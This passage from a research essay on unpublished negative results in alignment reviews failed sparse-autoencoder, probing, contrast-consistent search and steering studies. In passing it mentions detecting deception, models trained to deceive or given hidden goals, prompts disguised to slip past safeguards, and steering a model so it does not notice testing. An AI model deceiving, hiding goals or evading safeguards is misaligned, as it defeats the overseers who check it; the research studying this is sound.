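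Nobody seems to have published a rate of any of these kinds for alignment research, though counts of papers exist. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They call the omission of unpublished research a potentially significant limitation, because companies may hold work back for commercial or security reasons, or because nobody wants to write a paper. They also left out research that companies released in other forms, where many failures in alignment research are reported.

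Fellowship programmes such as MATS, SPAR and AI Safety Camp could supply the missing list of attempted projects. They take people on for a limited time to work on safety projects, so their records should show what each person or team set out to do. Foundations that fund safety research have similar records of their grants. None of these organisations has a widely known figure for the share of its failed projects that became public.

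A researcher could repeat the TESS study on a fellowship cohort. The list of projects would have to start from admissions, because final presentations leave out abandoned projects. In the first weeks, each team would record its question, method, baseline and the result that would count as a failure. Fellows often change direction, so every idea that led to an experiment would need its own entry.

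About a year after the programme ended, the researcher would search preprint servers, forums and code repositories, then write to everyone whose project did not turn up. Franco and colleagues left out the most recent TESS studies because the researchers had not had time to publish, but a year should be enough in a field where people post their work quickly. Two people who did not know which projects were public would sort the projects into those that worked, those with mixed results, those that failed and those that never reached the deciding comparison. Without the last category, unfinished projects would inflate the number of negative results. The study would also record how public each result was, since a failure can be written up and still be hard to find.

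One cohort would probably be too small for a precise estimate. Suppose that 60% of successes and 20% of failures become public. With 40 successes and 40 failures, the study would measure the 40-point difference to within about 20 points. Narrowing that margin to 10 points would take 160 of each, so several cohorts or programmes would have to pool their records.

People who do not reply could also skew the estimate, since their projects may be the ones that went worst. If 16 of 40 known failures were public, the publication rate would be 40%. If ten untraced projects were also unpublished failures, the rate would be 32%. The study should report both figures.

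The result would describe fellows, who need something to show for their time when they apply for jobs. Company staff need public write-ups less and have more reasons to keep them internal, so their publication rate could be much lower.

### Whether the psychology figures carry over

Without such a study, the TESS figures are a natural starting point for a guess about alignment. Alignment researchers may publish a larger share of their null results because they can post informally, without a journal's approval. If TESS researchers had posted every null result they wrote up, the public share would have risen from 21% to 35%. The other 31 null results were never drafted, but some of them might have appeared as short posts, which take less work than papers. However, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum were open to short posts long before 2025, and published negative results on sparse autoencoders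 were still scarce until then.

Alignment may leave a larger share of its null results unpublished, because many of its experiments take little time or money. TESS researchers had to win a competitive grant before collecting any data. Franco and colleagues argue that this should have made them keener to publish null results, and that the bias is unlikely to be milder in other social science. Someone who trains a linear probe in an afternoon loses little by dropping it and trying something else.

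Quick experiments also make it harder to say what counts as a study. If a team tries eight ways of steering a model and publishes only the one that works, the project counts as one published success, but counting each attempt adds seven unpublished failures. TESS mostly avoids this problem because each entry in its archive is a separately approved experiment. The count by attempt is the useful one for a newcomer about to try one of the seven, although a failure after a single afternoon's work is much weaker evidence than a large survey experiment.

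The TESS finding most likely to hold in alignment is that null results mostly disappear before anyone writes them up, since alignment has fewer gatekeepers to reject them later. The 65% figure does not carry over. It is reasonable to guess that most failed attempts in alignment never become public, but the share of failed projects that never do could be well above or well below 65%.

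## Sparse autoencoders: a negative result that was published

Before 2025, a researcher deciding whether to work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) could find many papers on building better ones but very few on tasks where they had failed. In early 2025, two teams with some members in common tested SAEs against simpler methods and found that the SAEs mostly did worse. Both teams published the details, including what they had expected and how their conclusions changed during the work.

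### What researchers hoped SAEs would do

Nobody has a list of the concepts that a language model uses internally. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite a model's activations as a few active features, seemed able to produce one without anyone specifying the concepts in advance. Interest grew quickly after two groups showed promising results in 2023. In its first progress update on interpretability, the Google DeepMind team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them.

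Without a list of true concepts, researchers judged SAEs mainly by how accurately they reconstructed the activations with a given number of active features. New designs kept improving this score, but in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the DeepMind team asks what a lower but still non-zero error means and how it would help anyone understand what SAEs can do. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and now thinks it made significant tactical errors by relying on such scores.

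A more convincing test is whether SAEs help with a task that people already care about. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues looked for such tests in early 2025 and found three promising ones. Each was a detailed study of a single example, and the rigour of the baselines varied. They knew of only two negative results, which they called surprisingly few. One found that SAE features were worse than the model's own neurons at separating geographic facts. The other found that suppressing SAE features was less effective than simpler methods at making a model forget knowledge about bioweapons.

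So few negative results could mean that hardly anyone had tried SAEs on real tasks, or that people had tried, lost and moved on.

### The test on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* focuses on probing, where linear probes were already widely used and took little compute. Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks ranged in difficulty from spotting the phrase "living room" in a sentence to judging from a headline whether the story had run on a newspaper's front page.

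To build an SAE probe, they ran Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, on each prompt and took the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word). The SAE converted these into a list of feature activations, h. For each feature i, they compared its average over the positive examples with its average over the negative ones:

|mean₁(hᵢ) − mean₀(hᵢ)|

The researchers kept the k features with the largest differences and fitted a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, to those features alone. They used k = 16 for probes that a person could easily read and k = 128 for better performance.

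An SAE loses some information in the activations, so the team did not expect it to perform best when clean data were plentiful. They hoped it would perform best when data were poor, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features is less likely to fit noise.

The baselines were five methods applied to the raw activations, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and the team tried ten settings for each. To compare them with SAEs, the team imagined a practitioner who has a "quiver" of methods, picks the one that scores best on validation data (examples set aside for this choice), and then measures it once on separate test data. They did this with and without SAE probes in the quiver. The difference in test scores shows how much a practitioner gains from having SAEs.

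With plentiful, balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs did no better under the harder conditions.

| Condition | What the researchers varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | Positive examples from 5% to 95% of the data | No average gain |
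| Noisy labels | 0 to 50% of training labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Shifted test data | Eight datasets with altered or translated prompts | Often worse than logistic regression |

The quiver method needs validation data that resemble the test data, so for the last two conditions the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. In the first two conditions, the method selected SAE probes for up to 40 datasets, so the probes could have improved the results on many of them.

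The "living room" task shows one way they failed. A single SAE feature identified the phrase in English almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99 out of 1. When the researchers translated the test prompts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. The feature responded to the English words and did not fire at all on the French phrase.

The team also checked whether SAE probes failed on shifted data because they relied on irrelevant features. They asked a language model to rank eight features by relevance and removed the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the AUC lost to the shift, so the features themselves seemed to generalise badly.

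They also tested eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better at probing when data was plentiful, but the trend was not statistically significant. Better reconstruction apparently helped very little on this task.

### How the early wins disappeared

The team's first results, on about 60 datasets, had been much more favourable. SAE probes beat the baselines in 27% of the combinations of dataset and training-set size, and in 35% of those with fewer than 34 training examples. With 30% of the labels flipped, they won on over 40% of the datasets. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes what happened to several of these wins.

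The wins on noisy data depended partly on choosing the best method after seeing the test scores. If a researcher adds a method and reports the higher of the two test scores, the result cannot go down, even if the new method is useless. When the team chose by validation score, they could not reliably predict whether the SAE or the baseline would do better on the test data. They concluded that their earlier choices had probably been right by chance.

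SAE probes also won more often when they used the whole prompt instead of only the last token. Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAEs when they took each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. On 60 of the datasets, this method raised the share on which SAE probes won from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the baseline still used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues built a baseline that learns how much weight to give each token, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%. Anthropic had also given its baseline the whole prompt, but that baseline used the maximum of each raw activation, which works poorly because single activations seldom have a meaning of their own.

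The interpretability results only partly held up. In one dataset of text by people and by ChatGPT, the best SAE feature for telling them apart responded to full stops. ChatGPT's texts ended in a full stop more often, so a probe could score well without learning anything about style. The team first thought that only an SAE could have revealed this. Nanda suggested running the ordinary logistic regression on a large collection of other text to see where it responded most strongly, and that was also on punctuation.

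An SAE feature pointed to many apparent labelling errors in a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Logistic regression could also find these errors, but the single feature was considerably more accurate when the researchers tested both only on the sentences they believed were mislabelled. They identified these sentences by a majority vote of three language models, so the feature's advantage is only as reliable as that vote.

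Kantamneni and colleagues did not claim to have refuted SAEs. They acknowledged that SAE probes might have beaten the baselines with more work, and cited another group that had beaten baselines on safety-related data with several modifications. That group's baselines, however, used only a single token. Kantamneni and colleagues wrote that they had wanted SAEs to do better than the baselines, which makes it less likely that they had neglected the SAE probes.

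### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

The DeepMind team was running a similar test at the same time. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. As a test, they tried to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They expected a probe on a few SAE features to pick up the essential concept and ignore accidental patterns in the training data, and so work better on unfamiliar requests.

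The researchers used 4,046 examples for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the out-of-distribution test. Some harmful requests were disguised with wording meant to get past a model's safeguards, and some harmless ones contained alarming text. The out-of-distribution test drew on different sources and used new disguises, so a probe could not succeed by memorising the ones used in training.

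A dense linear probe, which reads the whole activation vector, had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 out of distribution. The best single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features fitted the training data and worked on new examples of the same kind, but were clearly weaker out of distribution, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

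The team then tested whether their SAEs had missed features specific to chat because they were trained on general text. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data helped, but closed only about half the gap to the dense probe. Training new SAEs entirely on chat data worked about as well.

A further experiment suggested that the SAEs were discarding information that mattered out of distribution. The researchers trained a linear probe on the original SAE's reconstructions of the activations, which let the probe use every feature at once. It scored only 0.002 lower than a probe on the real activations on in-distribution test data, but 0.048 lower out of distribution. With a fine-tuned SAE, the out-of-distribution gap was still 0.039.

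Smith and colleagues list several possible explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, so even a perfect SAE would struggle. The SAEs may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some, or they may represent accidental patterns as clearly as meaningful ones. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true but said their data did not allow a clear conclusion.

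The comparison was also slightly unfair to SAEs. While inspecting SAE features, the team had found one that responded to question marks and separated the two classes well, because only the harmless examples included questions. They removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. They doubted they would have noticed the question marks using only linear probes, unless they had read the examples by hand.

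The team did not think the material was a good fit for a paper and released it as a collection of short reports. The public version still has two "TODO" notes in place of cross-references and includes an unfinished method for removing SAE features that fire too often. The team said they would probably have checked the method further if they had continued with SAEs, but preferred to release it as it was. A LessWrong moderator promoted the post, praising both the negative results and the team's measured response to them.

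The team announced in the post that it was giving fundamental SAE research a lower priority for now. It planned to study other subjects, including models deliberately trained to deceive and the differences between models. The team expected SAEs to remain useful in some situations, but thought the field had probably put too many resources into them.

### Whether sparse probing tests SAEs

Sam Marks, who had used SAE features to remove bias from a classifier, disagreed with how the team interpreted its experiment. He argued that even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly into concepts people understand, a probe limited to a few of them might not generalise much better than an ordinary one. Marks thought it was reasonable for the experiment to test whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, but he saw the failure as evidence about the limits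 of interpretability in general rather than about SAEs in particular.

The dispute is about how likely a good SAE was to pass the test. Suppose a reader gives SAEs a 0.50 chance of decomposing activations well, and a bad SAE would pass with probability 0.1. By Bayes' rule, a failure lowers the reader's estimate to 0.18 if a good SAE would pass with probability 0.8, but only to 0.44 if a good SAE would pass with probability 0.3. These numbers are illustrative, but the DeepMind team began with something like the first assumption, and Marks held something closer to the second.

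Other readers gave reasons to side with Marks. One pointed out that the people who label a dataset decide what counts as harmful, while the model may use a slightly different concept. A linear probe learns the labellers' concept directly. An SAE might correctly find the model's concept and still score worse, even though that concept could be better for predicting what the model will do. This reader suggested testing how well SAEs predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it would refuse a request.

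A reader of the 113-dataset study raised a related objection, that the researchers had used the same layer of the model for every task. Some concepts might exist at that layer only as combinations of many features. A probe limited to a few features would then fail even with an ideal SAE, while the baselines could combine hundreds of weak clues. The respondent conceded that testing several layers would be fairer, but doubted that it would make much difference.

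Nanda told Marks that this experiment was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. SAEs had also failed on several practical tasks, including unlearning and probing in difficult conditions, and researchers had found many faults in them, such as missing features and features that fail to fire when they should. The few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovering things, and he thought good uses would be easier to find if SAEs worked as well as people had hoped. He would have been satisfied if SAEs had come close to linear probes, but he saw the size of the gap as a sign that SAEs had not found the right concepts. Members of his team disagreed about how much weight to give the probing result.

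Even if each test is as uninformative as Marks believed, four independent failures would lower the chance in the example from 0.50 to about 0.27. But the actual failures were not fully independent. Both probing studies used versions of Gemma 2 9B, activations from layer 20 and SAEs from the same public collection. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also worked on both. A defect in that collection could have affected both results. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced this risk by repeating their core experiments on a Llama model with SAEs from another group.

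Marks accepted much of this evidence but thought some of it counted against interpretability as a whole. He regarded a linear probe as ordinary machine learning if it only classifies inputs and nobody uses the direction it finds to understand the model. If such a probe performs best, that suggests the task did not need interpretability. He proposed a fairer test in which people use their understanding of SAE features to decide which ones a classifier may use. The earlier experiment with relevance rankings was similar, but a language model made the judgements and the researchers tried only three tasks.

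### SAEs after the negative results

Later in 2025, the DeepMind team extended its change of direction beyond SAEs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* drops complete reverse-engineering of neural networks as the team's main aim. It recommends that researchers instead choose a measurable task on current models that stands in for a longer-term safety goal, and try the simplest methods on it first. They can still follow their curiosity for a limited period, ideally about two weeks, before looking for a task that would show whether they have learned anything. The team says that without such tasks it would have struggled to reach a confident conclusion about SAEs.

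In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the team announced this approach, Nanda said that SAEs lose to linear probes and simple steering when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. But he called SAEs "actually pretty great" at suggesting explanations for model behavior that researchers do not understand. His team's examples include the finding that models internally distinguish people and things they can recall facts about from those they cannot, and evidence that models plan ahead.

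*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests more directly whether SAEs decompose activations well, using artificial data built from known features. The SAEs explained 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 9% of the true features. Marks's objection to sparse probing does not apply, because the test compares the SAEs' features with the true ones. How far the result applies to language models depends on how closely the artificial data resemble real activations.

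The same study compared ordinary SAEs on real activations with versions that kept either the feature directions or the pattern of activity fixed at random values.

| Measure | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Causal editing | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These small gaps support the 2025 finding, from tests on randomised models, that high scores on such measures are only weak evidence that an SAE works. The measures may be too crude to detect a real difference between the two kinds of SAE, but in that case researchers cannot use them to show that SAEs work either.

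Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, still defends SAEs for detection. It has worked with the technology company Rakuten on SAE probes that find personal data in text. Goodfire argues that recent evaluations may have underestimated SAEs in realistic conditions because they mostly used well-defined tasks with good labels and little change between training and test data. This description is wrong in important respects for the two studies above. Kantamneni and colleagues deliberately tested scarce data and corrupted labels, and both teams used test data that differed from the training data. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in SAEs. But neither study tested detection of personal data, where SAEs could have an advantage.

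People may also have concluded more from the negative results than the evidence supported. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, agarriga reports being told that SAEs don't work, with the implication that it would be better to work on something else, and calls this an overcorrection. The 2025 studies support the narrower conclusion that SAEs available at the time seldom beat simple methods at detecting a concept for which researchers already had labelled examples.

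Of the uses for SAEs, exploring unfamiliar data probably has the best support. Researchers can look up SAE features and their descriptions on existing public websites, which Kantamneni and Engels found considerably easier than getting the same information from a linear probe. They also expect SAEs to find some things that their probe-based method would miss, such as the second or third strongest accidental pattern in a dataset. Smith and colleagues suggest using SAEs on a small model to check data that will be used to train a probe on a larger model.

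It is less clear that SAEs are better for exploration than methods that take fewer resources. Someone replying to Marks compared them to clustering algorithms, which are useful for a first look at data but often divide it in unhelpful ways, and noted that methods which only examine a model's inputs and outputs don't require training an SAE. Marks had helped run an exercise in which researchers tried to discover a model's hidden goal. SAE-based techniques had initially looked like the best approach, but searching the training data by meaning was also a good baseline.

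## Probing, steering and training methods that failed with little record

The teams that tested sparse autoencoders (SAEs) published detailed write-ups of their negative results. Other failures in alignment research appear only in a footnote, an informal update or a paragraph of a paper about something else. The cases below all became public eventually, so they can't show how many failures never become public.

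### Probe directions that classify but do not steer

In April 2025, in the thread where Marks disputed what Google DeepMind's SAE tests had shown, a former participant in the MATS training programme described results his team had found in 2023. Linear probes were great classifiers, but their directions were useless for steering a model or removing a concept from it. A simpler direction, the difference between class means, worked for both classification and changing the model. He wrote that these results "only got published as Figure 12" of a larger paper, and that in hindsight a separate paper might have helped.

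His own comment pointed out that the team had also written a forum post, *Evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, which was online by 26 September 2023 and linked to the code. The team used Llama-2-7b-chat, an open model from Meta, and a dataset of paired scenarios in which one is more pleasant than the other. For instance, forgetting a protective mask on a visit to a pet store is rated more pleasant than forgetting it on a visit to a nursing home.

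At each layer, the team looked for a direction v that represented pleasantness. One candidate was the weight vector of a logistic regression, which is a linear probe. Another was the average activation for the pleasant scenarios minus the average for the unpleasant ones. A third needed no training data at all, since it was just the activations for the word "Love" minus those for "Hate". The team then put every direction through three tests:

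- Classification: does the sign of v·x show which scenario in a pair is more pleasant?
- Steering: when the model continues a half-finished scenario, does adding v make the text more cheerful, and does subtracting it make the text gloomier?
- Removal: after replacing each activation x with x − (v·x/‖v‖²)v, which deletes its component along v, can a new classifier still recover the concept?

Logistic regression classified best, at about 83%, compared with about 78% for "Love" minus "Hate" and around 60% for random directions in the later layers. But in later layers its direction steered significantly worse than those from the other methods, and deleting it made no visible difference to the new classifier. Deleting the class-means direction worked about as well as LEACE, a method designed to erase concepts.

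The larger paper, *Representation Engineering* (October 2023), reports a similar experiment on the 13-billion-parameter version of the model and describes the result in the text as well as in the figure. Logistic regression was again the most accurate, but strengthening or suppressing the direction it found changed the model's behaviour little or not at all. The difference between class means did best overall.

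The two accounts differ on methods that need no labels. The paper reports that k-means, which sorts activations into clusters, had a strong effect in all three tests, but in the post it was poor at removal. The models were different sizes, which may explain the difference, but a reader who saw only the figure would think better of k-means than one who read only the post.

The MATS team suspected that logistic regression had picked up spurious correlations, patterns that help classify this dataset but don't affect what the model writes. That may be right, but a probe can fail in the same way without them. Suppose one activation is c + n, where c is the concept (+1 or −1) and n is unrelated noise, and a second activation is just n. The best probe subtracts the second from the first and gets exactly c. Its direction is (1, −1), so steering along it changes the second activation as much as the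 first, although the second has nothing to do with the concept. The difference between the class means has direction (1, 0), because the means differ only in the first activation.

The same example explains the removal test. Deleting the probe's direction leaves c/2 + n in both activations, and a new classifier can still recover c from that if the noise is small. Deleting the class-means direction leaves 0 and n, which contain no information about the concept.

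The team did the work in the summer of 2023 and published it within weeks, so insiders did not know the result long before everyone else. A reader of the post pointed out that an earlier paper on making models more truthful had found much the same about steering. The finding was public but easy to overlook because neither title mentions a failure of linear probes.

The positive half has spread further. When EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, wrote up some of its own probing work, it cited four sources from 2023 that found the difference between class means generalised well. The warning about probes is now common advice. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) list mistaking correlation for causation as the typical pitfall of probing, and recommend following any probe with an experiment that intervenes on the model.

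### Contrast-consistent search

Ordinary probes need labelled examples, which makes it hard to use them to find out what a model believes. People can label what is true, or what they think the model knows, but not what it actually knows. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Collin Burns and three co-authors, proposed a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS) that finds its direction without labels. CCS relies on the idea that a model's beliefs should be consistent, so if the model gives a statement a 0.9 probability of being true, it should give the negation 0.1.

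CCS starts by turning each question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activations for both versions and normalises them, to remove the obvious difference that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". It then trains a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and minimises

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

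The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything, which would be consistent but useless. A probe that answers 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that answers 0.5 twice has a loss of 0.25. CCS only sorts the questions into two groups, so researchers need outside information to decide which group is "true".

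The method therefore depends on whether anything besides knowledge is consistent in this way. Burns and his colleagues expected that few other features of a model would be. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that this does not follow from the loss itself. If h is any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe can answer p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The answers are 1 and 0 when h is 1, and 0 and 1 when h is 0. Both terms of the loss are zero in either case, so a probe that detects mentions of animals does as well as a perfect detector of knowledge.

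A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. With a slightly corrected version of the loss, for any probe there is another with the same loss that sorts the questions in any chosen way. Neither theorem shows that training would find such a probe or that it could be linear, so the team also ran experiments.

The researchers tested CCS on IMDb film reviews, using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. With an ordinary prompt, CCS separated positive reviews from negative ones well. The researchers then added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%). Many of the CCS probes now separated banana from shed perfectly, and whether a probe did so depended only on its random starting values. Two simpler methods that also use no labels, k-means and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction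 along which data vary most, picked up the extra word too.

The team acknowledged that nobody would put random words in a real dataset, so they tried more natural distractions. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a topic-classification test, examples in the prompt showed Alice always giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted her wrong answers, although PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate.

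The last kind of distraction is the most worrying for anyone who wants to use CCS. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy rose when the team told the model to interpret questions literally. If CCS were detecting what the model knows, this instruction should not matter. Without labels, a researcher could not tell which prompt gave the more accurate answers.

The team could not be certain what its probes had found instead. In the experiment with explicit opinions, a probe might track Alice's view or just whether two words in the prompt matched. Logistic regression trained on labels worked well in all the experiments, so the activations did contain the right information, but CCS was finding something more prominent.

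### When the doubts about CCS became public

Doubts about CCS appeared almost at once. According to Farquhar and colleagues, a forum post in December 2022, the month CCS came out, suggested that a model able to play many roles might have many truth-like features. In March 2023 Fabien Roger built several different probes with high accuracy and low CCS loss, so the loss did not single out one probe. In May Scott Emmons noticed from a comparison in the original paper that a simpler method, PCA on the differences between paired activations, was 97 to 98% as effective as CCS. A paper in July found that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth.

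The first objection was public within weeks, but the first critical paper took about seven months and the proofs took a year. Farquhar's team spent much of that time trying to turn CCS into a detector for deception. The team presumably had doubts before its paper came out in December 2023, but there is no public record of when they began. A newcomer who read forums would have known of the problems by the spring of 2023, while one who read only papers could have started a CCS project that summer without any warning.

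EleutherAI has described a failed project from spring 2023, in which researchers there and elsewhere tried to make CCS more robust. They had noticed that its results could vary greatly between runs, datasets and models. Their replacement, VINC-S, looks for a direction w that maximises wᵀAw, where the matrix A is a weighted sum of four parts. The first three favour directions along which statements differ a lot, paraphrases get similar scores, and a statement and its negation get opposite scores. The fourth uses whatever trusted labels are available. The best w is the top eigenvector of A, which a computer can find directly, so the result doesn't depend on random starting values as it can when training a probe.

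The mathematics also explains why PCA came so close to CCS. For any two quantities,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The scores of a statement and its negation are therefore likely to move in opposite ways along a direction where the difference between the two varies a lot. This means that PCA on contrast pairs already selected for a kind of consistency. Farquhar and colleagues thought it did not, so they took the agreement between CCS and PCA as a sign that the consistency condition did little. EleutherAI's derivation weakens that argument but does not affect the proofs.

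The team tested probes on models from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023). Each model answers truthfully when the name Alice is in the prompt and makes systematic errors when the name is Bob. The team trained the probes on easy questions with Alice and tested them on harder questions with Bob, where a good probe should still find the true answer. Averaged over all layers, the best versions of VINC-S scored an AUC of 0.648 (chance is 0.5), compared with 0.63 for the difference between class means and 0.611 for PCA on contrast pairs.

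EleutherAI called the empirical side of the project largely unsuccessful. The best versions all left out the term for consistency between a statement and its negation, and including it made results worse overall across layers. This is more direct evidence against the central idea of CCS than the agreement with PCA is, but it comes from one benchmark, and the team notes that the activations it used were unlike those in the models' final training.

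The team shared its results "in the spirit of transparency". The write-up cites work from December 2023, so it appeared at least half a year after the spring project. In the meantime, anyone with the same idea for repairing CCS could have repeated the work. The reported results come from a benchmark that did not exist when the project started, and there is no record of when the team concluded that the method had failed, so it is unclear how much of the delay came after that conclusion.

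*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tried to fix CCS with a better normalisation. It argues that the existing one removes only the most prominent feature of a contrast pair, the difference in wording, and that the next most prominent may not be knowledge either. The new normalisation might deal with distractions like "Banana", but Farquhar and colleagues expected a harder problem to remain, because a capable model can represent what many different people believe, and each set of beliefs is about as consistent as the model's own.

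### Steering vectors against prompts

Steering had looked promising in 2023, when *Representation Engineering* reported that steering with an honesty direction raised a 13-billion-parameter model's score on TruthfulQA from 35.9% to 42.4%. Computing a new direction for each input raised the score to 54.0% but took more than three times as much computation to run. Prompting the model to be more truthful did not raise the score.

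Later tests were less favourable. Tan and colleagues (2024) found that a steering vector's effect varied widely between inputs, and that for some behaviours it did not survive reasonable changes to the prompt. Citing this work, Lan and colleagues warn that steering may degrade on unfamiliar data and advise testing it on diverse benchmarks. There seems to be no public account of when users of steering vectors first noticed the problem, so it is unknown whether, or for how long, they knew about it before it was published.

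In 2025, Wu and colleagues released AxBench, a benchmark they used to compare steering methods with prompting. Prompting beat every steering method they tested, and steering with SAE features also did worse than simpler baselines. A language model gives each output three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contains the target concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

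This conflicts with the TruthfulQA result less directly than it might seem. AxBench tests whether a model can be made to bring up a concept, which is easy to request in a prompt. Doing better on TruthfulQA requires overcoming a model's tendency to repeat misconceptions, which may respond less well to a request. The case for steering is probably strongest where a prompt would defeat its own purpose, such as when the aim is to stop a model from noticing that it is being tested.

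At least one team had publicly reported mixed results with SAE steering before AxBench. In its first progress update, in 2024, Google DeepMind used SAEs to analyse some existing steering vectors. The team could sometimes build a better vector from SAE features but struggled in other cases, and it hoped to work out why later. The update's summary presents these mixed results alongside progress on interpreting steering vectors, and a reader could easily remember only the successes.

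A smaller failure, with an even thinner record, appears in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, where a researcher explained his change of field around the end of 2024. As an example of the obstacles he had met, he said he had looked for the circuits that make Gemma-2b, a small Google model, refuse requests, and had largely found nothing interesting. A footnote adds that SAEs trained on the base model, the version before it learns to act as an assistant, had shown no interesting refusal features either. He says others have since confirmed this independently.

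He gives no details of the search, so his own result would be weak evidence without the confirmation. He had spent about six months on interpretability, so the result could not have stayed private for much longer than that. But a footnote is easy to miss, and whoever confirmed the result may not have known that he had already tried.

### Whether interpretable features steer better

AxBench left open why SAE features steered poorly, and one possible reason was that the SAEs were not interpretable enough. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested this by training 90 SAEs on three language models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe what a feature responds to and then predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering with the AxBench score.

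Kendall's τ between the rankings of SAEs by interpretability and by steering performance was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. The measure runs from −1, when the rankings disagree on every pair of SAEs, to 1, when they agree on every pair. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, so choosing SAEs by interpretability is only slightly better than choosing at random.

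The link between interpretability and steering was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active features at a time. It was −0.22 among those with about 520, but each group had only 15 SAEs, and the confidence interval for the negative figure runs from −0.59 to 0.16. The study therefore can't show that interpretability hurts steering in less sparse SAEs.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the choice of features caused the problem. Many SAE features have little effect on what a model writes, even when their meaning is clear. They measured how much amplifying each feature changed the model's confidence about the next token, and kept the features with large effects. This raised the steering score by an average of 52.52% over the best existing selection method. Among the selected features, the link between interpretability and steering disappeared (τ ≈ 0).

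Some earlier failures of SAE steering may therefore have been false negatives, where researchers had a usable SAE but picked the wrong features. But a gain over another way of choosing features does not show that SAEs can beat prompting, and each concept's final score rested on only five instructions. The result also weakens a popular argument for steering with SAEs, that features people can understand should give them better control.

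### A failed way to revive dead features

Training an SAE often leaves it with dead features, which never activate and so waste capacity. The usual remedy at the start of 2024 was resampling, which gives dead features new starting values during training. That January, Anthropic's interpretability team proposed an alternative called ghost grads, an extra loss term that gives dead features a training signal to bring them back into use.

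When Google DeepMind replicated ghost grads for its first progress update, the method did worse than resampling. The team then multiplied the extra term by the proportion of dead features, so that the term shrank as fewer features were dead. This made ghost grads competitive with resampling, which suggests that the original idea was sound and its weighting was wrong. The method was still no better, and the team saw no compelling reason to switch.

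The same update covers several other attempts. DeepMind tried some of the training advice from Anthropic's February update and adopted only one item, an optimiser setting that sometimes helped and sometimes made no difference. It also tried to train SAEs on Tracr models, which are small networks that researchers build from a known program so that they know which features an SAE should find. The team had to compress these networks to make the exercise realistic, but came to suspect that compression might be very hard without changing how the networks compute their answers. Another toy model was too simple for the team to learn much about language models from it.

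Informal updates worked quickly in this case. Anthropic proposed ghost grads in one update, and within months DeepMind reported the problem in one of its own, without either team having to write a paper. This helped people who were training SAEs at the time and followed both laboratories' updates. The details matter less now that DeepMind has given SAE research a lower priority.

### Training models without reliable labels

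CCS only read a model's activations, but a related line of work trains the model itself when people can't supply reliable labels. One version, weak-to-strong generalisation, trains a strong model on labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Burns worked on this after CCS, and in 2023 he and his colleagues found that making a model give the same answer to different paraphrases of a question did not help.

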